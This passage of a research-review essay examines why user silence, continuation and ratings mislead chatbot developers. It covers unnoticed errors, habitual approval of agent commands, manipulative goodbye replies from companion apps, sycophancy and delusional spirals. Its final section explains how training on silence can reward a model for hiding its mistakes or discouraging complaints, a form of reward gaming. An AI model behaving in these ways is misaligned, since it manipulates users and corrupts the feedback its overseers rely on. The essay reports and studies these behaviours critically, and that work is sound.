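| Confidence trap | The chatbot states something false with certainty and the user accepts it |
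| Drift | The conversation loses touch with the original request |
| Death spiral | The user keeps asking or correcting, and the chatbot keeps giving much the same answer |
| Contradiction unravel | The chatbot reverses an earlier claim without acknowledging it |
| Partial recovery | The chatbot or the user corrects a failure, but only in part |
| Mystery failure | The request fails for no identifiable reason |

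The first three were the most common, and each appeared in more conversations than visible failure did. The 4.5 litres of paint would be a confidence trap. The mystery category contained only 10 conversations, but the annotator may have missed some failures, since it could only classify the ones it detected.

### How far to trust the annotator

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 often disagreed when they read the conversations and labelled them directly, so Potts and Sudhof split the work into two stages. Three models first tagged each turn with smaller observations, such as "the user corrects the AI" or "factual error". The annotator then chose the final labels from a short report of those tags, without seeing the conversation.

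On a sample of 10,000 conversations, this raised the agreement between Opus and GPT-5.4 from 86% to 94%, and Cohen's kappa from 0.62 to 0.84. The percentages overstate how often the models chose the same label, because they treat the four possible labels (none, visible, invisible and mixed) as separate yes-or-no decisions. When two annotators choose different labels, they are still counted as agreeing on the two that neither chose. The models gave different labels to about 28% of conversations without the reports and about 12% with them.

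Some of the improvement probably came from giving both models the same report. If the first stage missed a false date in a history answer, both annotators would miss it too and count as agreeing. Agreement between the models was also higher on what users did than on whether answers were right, with a kappa of 0.70 for users correcting the chatbot and 0.49 for factual errors. Finding an invisible failure depends mostly on judging the answer, since the user gives little sign of it. Potts and Sudhof each reviewed 100 conversations while developing the categories, but they do not report how often people agreed with the final labels.

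To see whether newer models fail in the same way, the researchers had four of them answer 2,000 requests from single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and the great majority of the remaining failures were still classed as invisible. That classification means little here because no user saw the new answers. The absolute rates are also rough. Based on the totals for the main sample, about 57% of single-message conversations failed, compared with 41.7% in the smaller sample.

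### Users who do not notice

Experiments with planted errors avoid the annotator problem because the researchers know which answers are wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think of 10. Some participants could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, with a short explanation each time.

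In the first study, with 359 people, those without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when the assistant was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, although they consulted it only about half the time. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and confidence did not fall significantly among those who faced more wrong answers.

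Adopting the assistant's answer as one's own is a stronger sign of approval than silence, but participants were only 1.16 times as likely to adopt a right answer as a wrong one. If an answer had an estimated 80% chance of being right, adoption would raise that to 82% by Bayes' rule. The puzzles were designed to mislead, so the ratio should be higher for errors that look odd at first sight.

In another experiment, silence was slightly more common after wrong answers. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that participants asked a follow-up question 34.4% of the time when the assistant was right and 29.2% of the time when it was wrong. A developer who treated the lack of a follow-up as approval would therefore have approved a slightly larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. When the assistant was wrong, participants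 also spent about eight seconds less on the question and were slightly more confident in their own answers, though only 24.6% of those answers were correct, compared with 67.2% when the assistant was right. One explanation in the paper is that the wrong answers matched what participants already believed.

Repeated use does not necessarily teach people which assistants to doubt. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had undergraduates answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an assistant. In the third experiment, with 420 participants, the assistant was right about all of the first four questions or wrong about all four. On the fifth, it disagreed with a correct answer that participants had given with an average confidence of 95%. The experiment also varied whether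 participants learned the correct answer after each question, and whether they had a conversation with the assistant or saw only a single line stating its answer. The table gives the share who switched to the wrong answer.

| | Told the correct answer each time | Never told |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, assistant right so far | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, assistant wrong so far | 21% | 48% |
| One-line hint, assistant right so far | 25% | 19% |
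| One-line hint, assistant wrong so far | 6% | 16% |

Participants who learned the correct answers became much more wary of the assistant that had misled them. Among those who did not, the assistant's record made no significant difference to how wary they were. Chat users are usually closer to the second group, since they tend to ask about things they don't know and may learn the truth much later or not at all. However, Jones and colleagues instructed the assistant to persuade and allowed it to give false information, so an ordinary chatbot may defend its mistakes less skilfully.

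### What makes people more likely to accept an error

A fluent argument makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer. Jones and colleagues found in their third experiment that 42% of participants switched to the wrong answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after a bare hint. They also found that flattery was the strategy most associated with successful persuasion. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which people using a chatbot for product research tended to accept its first answer, and some users trusted chatbots over web search because the answers "sounded reasonable". Users may therefore complain less about a well-written wrong answer than about a correct one that is clumsily written.

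The effect of the assistant's confidence is harder to assess. Shaw and Nave's assistant always presented its errors confidently, so their results don't show how many people would have objected if it had expressed doubt.

Users are somewhat better at rejecting bad answers when they know the subject. When participants in a study by Jones and colleagues felt sure about a question, the assistant won its first argument 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. When they were unsure, it won about as often whether it was right or wrong. Shaw and Nave found that people with higher scores on a short reasoning test followed fewer wrong answers, while people who trusted AI more followed more of them. Potts and Sudhof found that visible failures were most over-represented in software development, where users are often experts and can run the code to check it. Silence from a programmer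 who has just run a function is therefore better evidence that the answer was good than silence from someone who has asked about a rare disease.

Time pressure did not clearly make people more willing to accept wrong answers. In Shaw and Nave's second study, half of the participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle. They followed 72.3% of the wrong answers the assistant gave them, compared with 74.6% for participants without a limit. The limit did make people worse at the puzzles. On one that everyone had to solve without the assistant, accuracy was 32.6% with the limit and 46.9% without it. In a third study, paying participants for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback weakened the effect of faulty answers but did not remove it.

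Small changes to the interface can also affect whether users notice errors. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared prompts that make users reflect on an AI's plans and drafts. Users who saw the "WhatIf" prompt missed errors significantly more often than those who saw the "Assumptions" prompt. Two versions of a product could therefore draw different numbers of complaints about equally bad answers.

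### Users who notice and say nothing

People can suspect an error and still accept it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) planted plausible misinformation in a model's answers while 77 participants solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips, then measured how much of it ended up in their finished work. According to a summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), the participants who relied most on the model copied whole paragraphs, did not read the task carefully at the start, and accepted misinformation despite hesitating. A chat log would not show the hesitation visible in a recording of the session, because it would contain only the next request.

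Jones and colleagues found a similar gap between judgement and behaviour. In their second experiment, where nobody received feedback, participants whose assistant had always misled them rated how often it had been wrong at 4.0 out of 7, compared with 3.0 among those whose assistant had always been right. Participants had apparently sensed a difference, but on the last question the misleading assistant still persuaded 89% of its users, compared with 90% for the honest one.

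To find out how much unspoken dissatisfaction shows in text, researchers need to know which answers disappointed users, regardless of what they wrote next. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) used 107 English conversations whose users had marked ChatGPT's disappointing answers. They labelled a user message as dissatisfied if it came straight after a marked answer, as 147 of 824 messages (17.8%) did. They then tested whether models could identify those messages.

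Their measure was AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. A model ranks the messages from most to least likely to be dissatisfied, and the researchers move a cut-off down the list. Precision is the share of messages above the cut-off that are dissatisfied. Recall is the share of all dissatisfied messages that are above it. AUPRC averages the precision over all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 100%, while a random one scores about 17.8%, because about 17.8% of the messages above any cut-off would be dissatisfied.

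The best model that read only the user's message, a small version of the language model BERT, scored 33.1%, about 15 points above chance. If 178 of 1,000 messages come from dissatisfied users, a model with a precision of 33% at every cut-off would have to flag about 270 messages to find half of the 178, and about 180 of the flagged messages would be false alarms.

Even the 15 points overstate what users reveal. The same small model scored 32.0% when it read only ChatGPT's answer, and the difference from its score with the user's follow-up message is well within the variation between test runs. It may have learned which kinds of answer tend to disappoint people, without any help from their reactions. GPT-5.1, which was given instructions instead of being trained on the data, scored 25.9% from the user's message and 20.3% from the answer, so the message did help it.

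Comparing a message with the user's previous one sometimes helped detect dissatisfaction. Adding the previous message raised the score of one method, which looks for unusual messages, from 20.0% to 32.8%. One user asked for an Instagram profile text for a watch shop and then replied "SHORTER", which is hard to interpret without the earlier request. Another user wrote "10 more" and then "5 more", and marked the answer in between as dissatisfying, although the second request looks like interest.

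Pipelines can also record dissatisfaction that the user did not report. In a small Japanese sample, a user told the assistant that it had the wrong television programme, which most pipelines would have recorded as a complaint, but the user had not marked the answer as dissatisfying.

These results suggest that much dissatisfaction shows only faintly in text, but they don't establish how much doesn't show at all. The dataset is small, and messages from one conversation could appear in both the training and the test data. A low score may also reflect weak models, and a better model might detect more dissatisfaction. The labels record disappointment, not errors, so a user who was happy with a false answer counts as satisfied.

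### Approval by habit

Even when users must press a button to approve each step, their approvals may be unreliable feedback, because people who see the same question dozens of times a day may stop reading it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked by default for permission before each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, so they evidently pay more attention to some questions than to others.

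Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a 97% approval rate does not prove that users were careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the figures to argue for replacing permission requests with an automatic check. Even so, habit is probably part of the reason the refusal rate fell within sessions.

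If people approve 97% of safe commands, they are at first about 1.17 times as likely to approve a safe command as a dangerous one. After 50 requests, the ratio falls to 1.02, so an approval is almost no evidence that the command is safe. These ratios are approximate because they combine data from real users and paid testers, but they show that an explicit signal can become as uninformative as silence.

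Experienced users of the agent often stop approving individual steps. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its agents, describes this as trust building up gradually, but adds that some users may just be changing the default settings to suit themselves. New users let the agent run without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rises to over 40% with experience. The study also reports that experienced users interrupt the agent more often.

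The two trends are compatible. Someone who approves every command can stop a bad one by refusing it, but someone who has turned off approval requests has to interrupt the agent. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, on which the agent goes wrong more often. Either way, a developer should not treat an automatic approval as the user's judgment of a particular step. An interruption is better evidence because the user has to be watching and decide to act, but the absence of one is informative only if the user was watching.

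### Users who leave

Walkaways were the most common type of failure in Potts and Sudhof's data, and they also appeared in over 65% of the longer conversations. Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that walkaways are also the hardest failures to identify, because the only sign is that the user stops replying. When Opus and GPT-5.4 read the conversations directly, they agreed on walkaways barely more often than chance (kappa 0.16). Kappa rose to 0.81 when both worked from the shared reports. Neither method could establish why a person had stopped. Saito and colleagues could not study these users because their method needs a message after the disappointing answer.

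The mix of users in the data also changes as people leave. Suppose 1,000 people try a social chatbot. Of these, 600 are satisfied and have an 80% chance of continuing after each answer, and 300 are dissatisfied and have a 40% chance. The other 100 are attached to the chatbot, perhaps emotionally, and have a 95% chance whether or not the answers are good. The table shows how many from each group remain to receive later answers.

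| | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Attached | Share dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive a first answer | 600 | 300 | 100 | 30% |
| Receive a third answer | 384 | 48 | 90 | 9% |
| Receive a sixth answer | 197 | 3 | 77 | 1% |
| All answers received | 3,000 | 500 | 2,000 | 9% |

Dissatisfaction appears to have almost vanished by the sixth answer, even though nobody has changed their mind and no answer has improved. If the developer surveyed only the people who got that far, the chatbot would seem to please nearly everyone. The full log is also distorted, because dissatisfied people are 30% of users but receive 9% of the answers, while attached people are 10% of users and receive 36%. A reward model trained on every answer would therefore learn mostly about people who were inclined to stay.

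Counting each user once would restore the 30% only if the developer could tell who was dissatisfied. Most of the dissatisfied users leave after the first answer, so the log contains just one request and one answer for each of them.

With a task assistant, the distortion can go in the opposite direction, because satisfied users often leave first. The totals from Potts and Sudhof imply that about 71% of longer conversations contain a failure, compared with about 57% of single-message ones. Part of that difference arises because longer conversations contain more answers that can fail.

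### How much silence is satisfaction

Silence may still be a useful signal if most people who say nothing are content. The data from Saito and colleagues are consistent with this, since 82% of the messages followed an answer that the user had not marked as disappointing. Their dataset was built around disappointing answers, so the figure may not apply to ordinary logs, where satisfaction could well be more common. Many of the invisible failures that Opus found may also have been too minor to bother the user, such as an unnecessarily long answer.

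Even so, silence was only weak evidence of success in the main sample. Opus labeled 37% of all conversations as free of failures, compared with 43% of conversations with no user reaction to a failure. By those labels, a developer who counted every conversation in the second group as a success would have been wrong about 57% of them.

The same rule looks much better with newer models. Suppose 10% of answers are bad and users react to 21% of the bad ones, the rate in the whole sample. An answer that draws no reaction would then have a 92% chance of being good. If users reacted to half of the bad answers, as in the longer conversations, the chance would be 95%. But a developer who ignored users and labelled every answer good would be right 90% of the time. The 5% to 8% of answers that drew no reaction but were still bad would also tend to be the ones users are least able to check, so the wrong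 labels would be concentrated where the model most needs correcting.

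## Users who continue without benefiting

Some people keep talking to a chatbot when they would rather stop, or later wish they had stopped. Every answer they receive may be accurate, so a developer who could detect every bad answer would still miss these users. A log contains only people's choices, which sometimes differ from what they want on reflection.

### A user with two sets of preferences

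In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model of this conflict for feeds of posts and videos. They compare the user to a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will move it out of reach.

The model divides the user into an impulsive part and a reflective part. The impulsive part reacts first to each item, and if the item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective part decides. The reflective part also decides whether to visit the platform at all, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the user's real ones. The model has four quantities:

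- v is the average value of an item to the reflective part, for as long as that part wants more.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective part still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive part, a quality that Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

A session has two stages. In the first, the user wants to be there, gains v − W from each item, and stays for 1/(1 − q) items on average. In the second, the reflective part has had enough but the impulsive part carries on, for another p/(1 − p) items on average. The user gets nothing from these items and loses W on each. Adding the stages together gives

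average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, the user stays away, and both figures are zero.

Raising q or p makes sessions longer. As long as v is greater than W, a higher q adds items the user wants, while a higher p adds only items the user does not want. For a companion chatbot, suppose each answer is an item, with v = 2 and W = 1.

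| Version of the chatbot | q | p | Answers per session | Benefit per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Harder to leave | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Much harder to leave | 0.75 | 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| As hard to leave as the user will accept | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| Harder still | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| More worthwhile | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Two of these versions average eight answers per session. The user wants all eight answers from one version but only four from the other, where the time lost on the unwanted answers cancels the benefit of the rest. The developer cannot tell the two versions apart from session length alone.

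Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only p, sessions are longest exactly when the benefit has fallen to zero. The developer would see use grow with every change until the user suddenly quit. Moreish answers can still be good in their model, because an answer that is hard to resist may also be more valuable. If v rose with p in the example, so that v = 2 + p, the benefit would increase from 4 to 5 as p rose to 0.5, and longer sessions would be a good sign. Beyond that point, sessions would keep getting longer while the benefit fell. The benefit would reach zero at a p of about 0.88, when sessions averaged 11.5 answers.

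In this model, returning is better evidence of benefit than staying, because the reflective part of the user decides whether to return. This fits the Chai test, in which the reward for continuation lengthened conversations most but raised retention least. Still, returning shows only that the user expects some benefit, however small. Users in the model also estimate their benefit correctly, whereas a real user who overestimates it could keep returning even if it leaves them worse off.

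Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants its users to be happy. The harm in their model comes from treating behaviour as preference, so it would arise with a well-meaning developer as well as with one who sells advertising. They also distinguish moreishness from addiction, in which past use changes how a person feels both with and without the product. Their argument is theoretical and concerns feeds, but experiments on goodbyes provide evidence that chatbots can keep people in a conversation after they want to leave.

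### Saying goodbye and staying

A goodbye is useful evidence because the user is saying they want to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found goodbyes in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in each of two other collections. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations.

The researchers then tested six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations with each app, saying goodbye after four pairs of messages. Two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply used emotional pressure to keep the user there, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used such pressure, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness,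 produced no such replies. Chai's developers had published experiments with rewarding continuation, yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five, so these results don't show a simple link between that reward and manipulative replies.

To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to an AI companion built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a farewell and received one of six randomly chosen replies. They could leave immediately or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table shows the averages.

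| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Mentions one more thing it wants to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Objects that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

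All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the neutral one. The promise of one more thing worked best, by making people curious. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, those who received it after a 15-minute chat rated their curiosity at 68 out of 100, compared with 52 for those who received a neutral farewell. The two groups expected to enjoy continuing about equally (57 and 58). The effect was just as strong after a five-minute chat, so the tactic does not need an established relationship.

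Guilt did not explain why people stayed, although some of the replies seemed designed to cause it. Some people sent extra messages because they were angry and wanted to object. In the 250 continued conversations the researchers read, 75% of users repeated that they wanted to leave and 43% responded politely. One user who described a reply as "a little creepy" had also sent another message, so a reward model trained on continuation would score the chatbot's reply as a success.

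Retention data might not reveal a problem with the most effective tactic, which is promising the user one more thing. Begging and pretending to grab the user made people more inclined to quit, but this promise did not. A developer who checked both session length and intention to quit would therefore have seen only an improvement. However, these ratings came from people imagining a single exchange, and someone who encounters the same tactic every evening may tire of it.

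The experiment also doesn't show how much of the effect is due to manipulation. The neutral reply closed the conversation, while the others gave people something to answer. A harmless question about the user's plans might also have drawn extra messages, but the researchers did not test one. They also paid the participants, who had no existing attachment to the chatbot.

### Long conversations that did harm

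Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 19 people whose attachment to a chatbot had become far stronger and who had reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Some answered a public survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit that supports people whom AI has harmed emotionally. Journalists had already written about several of them. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

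The researchers kept only logs that showed signs of delusion, such as a belief that the user had discovered faster-than-light travel or woken a conscious machine. These logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and one person contributed 31% of the messages. Where the model was known, it was mostly OpenAI's GPT-4o.

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled the messages using 28 categories. Moore and colleagues then ran a separate regression for each category, with one data point for every message it could apply to:

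ln(messages remaining) = b0 + b1 × label + b2 × fraction of conversation completed + error

The label is 1 if the message belongs to the category and 0 if it doesn't. At the same relative point in the conversation, e^b1 is the expected remaining length when the label is 1 divided by the expected remaining length when it is 0. A b1 of 0.69 would mean that the expected remaining length is about twice as long when the label is 1.

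After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. The paper is inconsistent about messages in which the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient. The main text gives "more than 50%", apparently meaning more than 50% longer, while the chart's caption groups these messages with the romantic ones at more than double. The coefficients appear only as points on the chart, so the lower figure is safer to use.

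Neither result shows that these messages kept people talking. The regression compares messages at the same fraction of a conversation. At the halfway point, a 200-message conversation has 100 messages left and a 20-message one has ten, so the result mostly reflects that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. People may declare love because they have already been talking for hours. The formula also has no term for differences between participants, so the result could arise if the people who fell in love with their chatbots talked at length about everything. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that romantic messages and claims of sentience could either promote excessive use or result from it.

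The sample is also unrepresentative, because the researchers recruited people who had come to harm. They cite a survey in which 16% of American adults had used AI for companionship, but 19 selected cases are no basis for estimating how many of those users are at risk. Still, the cases show that someone can send tens of thousands of messages to a chatbot that is making their life worse. A training rule that rewards replies would count those messages as approval.

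### High ratings from users who may be losing out

A developer might hope to correct for this with explicit feedback. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked at Anthropic, tested whether people give lower ratings to conversations that could harm them. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A conversation has disempowerment potential if it could push someone towards any of these. For example, the chatbot might confirm a user's belief that the neighbours are spying on them, declare their partner toxic, or write every message they send to someone they are courting.

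In 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, the most common severe form was the potential to distort beliefs, which occurred in fewer than one in 1,000. Sharma and colleagues took the ratings from a separate collection of more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three forms, interactions with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

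The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, but those who had made judgements or taken actions that were not truly their own gave ratings well below average. The difference probably depends on whether users recognised the harm. People who had sent a message written by Claude to a partner or relative sometimes regretted it at once, and one said "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted a false belief still held it. Ratings can therefore reveal harm that users have noticed, but a user who has come to believe a conspiracy theory may be grateful for the help and rate it highly.

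These ratings come from the minority of users who choose to give them, and each applies to a whole conversation. Sharma and colleagues did not know how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer. Users in distress may give a thumbs-up more readily. However, the pattern held across subjects, so it does not arise only because people rate conversations about relationships more highly than those about code.

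Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial requests designed to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 candidates for each, and used the reward model to select among them. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as the candidates were on average. Unlike users' ratings, the reward model did not favour disempowering answers, but it did little to screen them out.

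Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or take their side, can have a similar effect on whether people want to come back. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a live study that asked participants about a conflict with another person. The table shows how much a sycophantic chatbot changed their average ratings, in points on the study's scales, after adjusting for their attitudes to AI, personality and background.

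| What participants rated | Effect of sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | +0.51 |
| Quality of its answers | +0.38 |
| Trust in its performance | +0.30 |
| Trust in its morals | +0.31 |
| Belief that they themselves were in the right | +1.06 |
| Likelihood of trying to repair the relationship | −0.51 |

The margin of error on the first figure runs from about 0.26 to 0.76, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The increase is a little larger than the difference associated with an attitude to AI that is one point more favourable (0.43). Participants reported only an intention to return, so the researchers would need to follow them for longer to learn whether they did.

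Combining these signals would not help the developer, because perceived quality, trust and willingness to return were all higher for the sycophantic chatbot and would appear to confirm one another. Some of the harm falls on the other person in the conflict, whose behaviour isn't logged and who can't rate the responses. Some participants may have been right to stand their ground, so a lower willingness to make amends isn't always harmful. But the chatbot's support made people surer of themselves whether or not they were right.

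### When heavy use helps

Many people have good reasons to talk to a chatbot often. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used a therapy chatbot improved significantly more than people on a waiting list. A waiting list is a lenient comparison, since almost any attention may be better than none. De Freitas and colleagues report earlier work in which companion chatbots eased loneliness, mainly because users felt heard. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) also cites studies that found less loneliness after even short-term use, and one that suggests chatbots may help prevent suicide.

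Another argument is that developers should respect adults' choices. Suppose a widower talks to a chatbot for two hours every evening, knows exactly what it is, and prefers this to television. A developer who shortened his conversations for his own good would be replacing his idea of a good evening with their own. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues think chatbots risk disempowering people by making value judgements for them, however well intended. They also argue that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself, and that losing a skill need not be either. A driver who relies on GPS may never learn to navigate by the stars, but is no less able to live by their own values.

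This argument also applies to the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. They treat what a person wants on reflection as what the person really wants, but someone might reasonably value an evening that ran longer than planned. Even on their account, the ideal host doesn't ban potato chips and can refill a bowl of salad.

Respect for choice gives much less support to the tactics that companion apps use when users try to leave. Someone who has said goodbye has chosen to stop, and a reply designed to reverse that decision works against their choice. A developer can let the widower talk for as long as he likes and still ensure that the chatbot says good night when he does, without deciding how much use is too much.

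Researchers have found it difficult to establish how much chatbot use is too much. OpenAI and MIT ran a randomised trial that used questionnaires to measure loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) lists two comparisons registered in advance. The first was between chatbots that used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and the second was between conversations that were personal, non-personal or on any subject. Participants received $100 for completing the study.

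Comparisons like these can show whether an engaging voice makes people more dependent than text does, but not whether heavy use makes people dependent, because neither comparison sets how much a person talks to the chatbot. Within each group, lonely people may choose to talk more, and talking more may also make them lonelier. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, about the same trial, notes that loneliness is both a cause and an effect of problematic internet use. It argues that high usage alone can't explain chatbots' effects on people.

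*Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a study of active users of companion chatbots, supports this caution. It found no significant direct relationship between session length and loneliness. The two were linked indirectly, through problematic use, which the study measured with a questionnaire. People who used chatbots more also had smaller social networks, but they may have turned to chatbots because they had few friends.

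Among the user groups in the same study, problematic use was highest in "Fulfilled Dependent Users" and "Lonely Moderate Users", with no significant difference between the two. If the labels are accurate, a developer would miss the lonely moderate users by looking only for heavy use, or the fulfilled dependent users by asking only whether people were content.

### What a developer could look for in a log

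How much a person uses a model doesn't show whether they are dependent on it or using it in a way they would endorse. Sharma and colleagues examined descriptions of 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe signs of reliance and found intensive use in almost all of them. This doesn't mean that most intensive users are dependent, because all of these conversations already showed signs of reliance.

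Better evidence comes from users acting against what they say they want, or feeling distressed at the thought of stopping. The table lists signs from the studies by Sharma and De Freitas and their colleagues, with an innocent explanation for each.

| Sign in the log | Why it suggests dependence | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The user says goodbye, then keeps replying | They wanted to leave and didn't | Politeness, or a new question |
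| The user plans to manage without the chatbot, then returns | They can't keep to their own decision | Their circumstances changed |
| The user is upset about message limits | Going without it is painful | They are in the middle of urgent work |
| The user asks whether to shower or eat first | They have handed over routine decisions | They have a condition that makes planning hard, and the help works |
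| The user dismisses friends, family and therapy | The chatbot is replacing other support | The other support was poor |
| The user regrets acting on the chatbot's words | They would not endorse this use on reflection | The advice was sound but turned out badly |

No single sign reliably identifies a dependent user. Suppose 100 of 1,000 heavy users are dependent, and 60% of them repeatedly say goodbye and stay, compared with 10% of the others. A developer who flagged users for this behavior would flag 60 dependent users and 90 others, so a flagged user would have a 40% chance of being dependent. That is too low to justify telling someone that they have a problem. It may be high enough to justify no longer counting the messages flagged users send after a goodbye as approval, since wrongly excluding a few messages does little harm.

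Finding the signs automatically would add more errors. When Moore and colleagues compared Gemini's labels with human readers' on 280 randomly chosen messages, the readers agreed with only 19 of the 49 labels Gemini had assigned. Gemini was much more reliable on some categories than others, and its labels closely matched people's on whether a chatbot had expressed romantic interest or claimed to be sentient. A developer would need to check each sign separately before relying on it.

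Detecting several of the signs also requires a record of the same person over weeks. Sharma and colleagues analysed conversations one at a time to protect privacy, so they could not see whether users who made a resolution later broke it. A developer could find out by linking each user's conversations, but would have to monitor the private lives of vulnerable people more closely.

Other differences don't appear in the log. Two people might each talk to a chatbot for two hours every night, in the same warm tone, and give it the same ratings. One has dinner with friends first, while the other has stopped answering friends' calls. If neither mentions this, the developer can't tell them apart without asking about their lives away from the chatbot and whether they are glad they spend that time with it.

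## What training on silence and continuation teaches a model

Training a chatbot on silence rewards it for drawing fewer complaints, which it can do by answering better, by making its faults harder to notice, or by making users less willing to object. In the paint example, it could learn to allow for both coats. It could also learn to leave out the working, because a user who sees 45 square metres divided by 10 is more likely to notice that the calculation covers only one coat. Or it could learn to add that it has double-checked the figure, which makes objecting feel rude.

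Continuation has the same weakness. People may keep talking because the chatbot is useful, hasn't finished their task, makes it hard to leave or perhaps has provoked them, as BlenderBot's more controversial replies may have done.

### Two styles of answer

In the earlier comparison of two chatbots, the worse one appeared better because its users complained less. The same figures can describe two answer styles that a single model could learn. Style B is wrong more often than style A, but its mistakes are harder to spot.

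| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 20% | 30% |
| Complaint probability | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Answers that draw a complaint | 4% | 3% |
| Answers that draw silence | 96% | 97% |
| Wrong answers that draw silence, as a share of all answers | 16% | 27% |

Rewarding silence selects style B. The gap is only one percentage point, but it would reach two standard errors with about 2,700 answers in each style, and a popular chatbot produces far more.

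If e is the error rate and c is the probability that a user complains about an error, users complain about e × c of all answers. Cutting the error rate by one percentage point therefore reduces complaints by c points, while cutting the complaint probability by one point reduces them by e points. In style A, either change reduces complaints by 0.2 points. In style B, fixing errors reduces them by 0.1 points and hiding errors by 0.3, so once training has moved the model to style B, it rewards a percentage point of concealment three times as much as a percentage point of accuracy. Concealment and accuracy may not be equally easy to learn, but the relative reward for concealment grows as complaints become rarer.

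### Simulated users who reward bad behaviour

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested whether training on users' ratings produces feedback gaming. A language model played the users and rated the chatbot's messages from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on both groups with KTO, then collected new conversations from the updated version, repeating the process until the ratings stopped rising.

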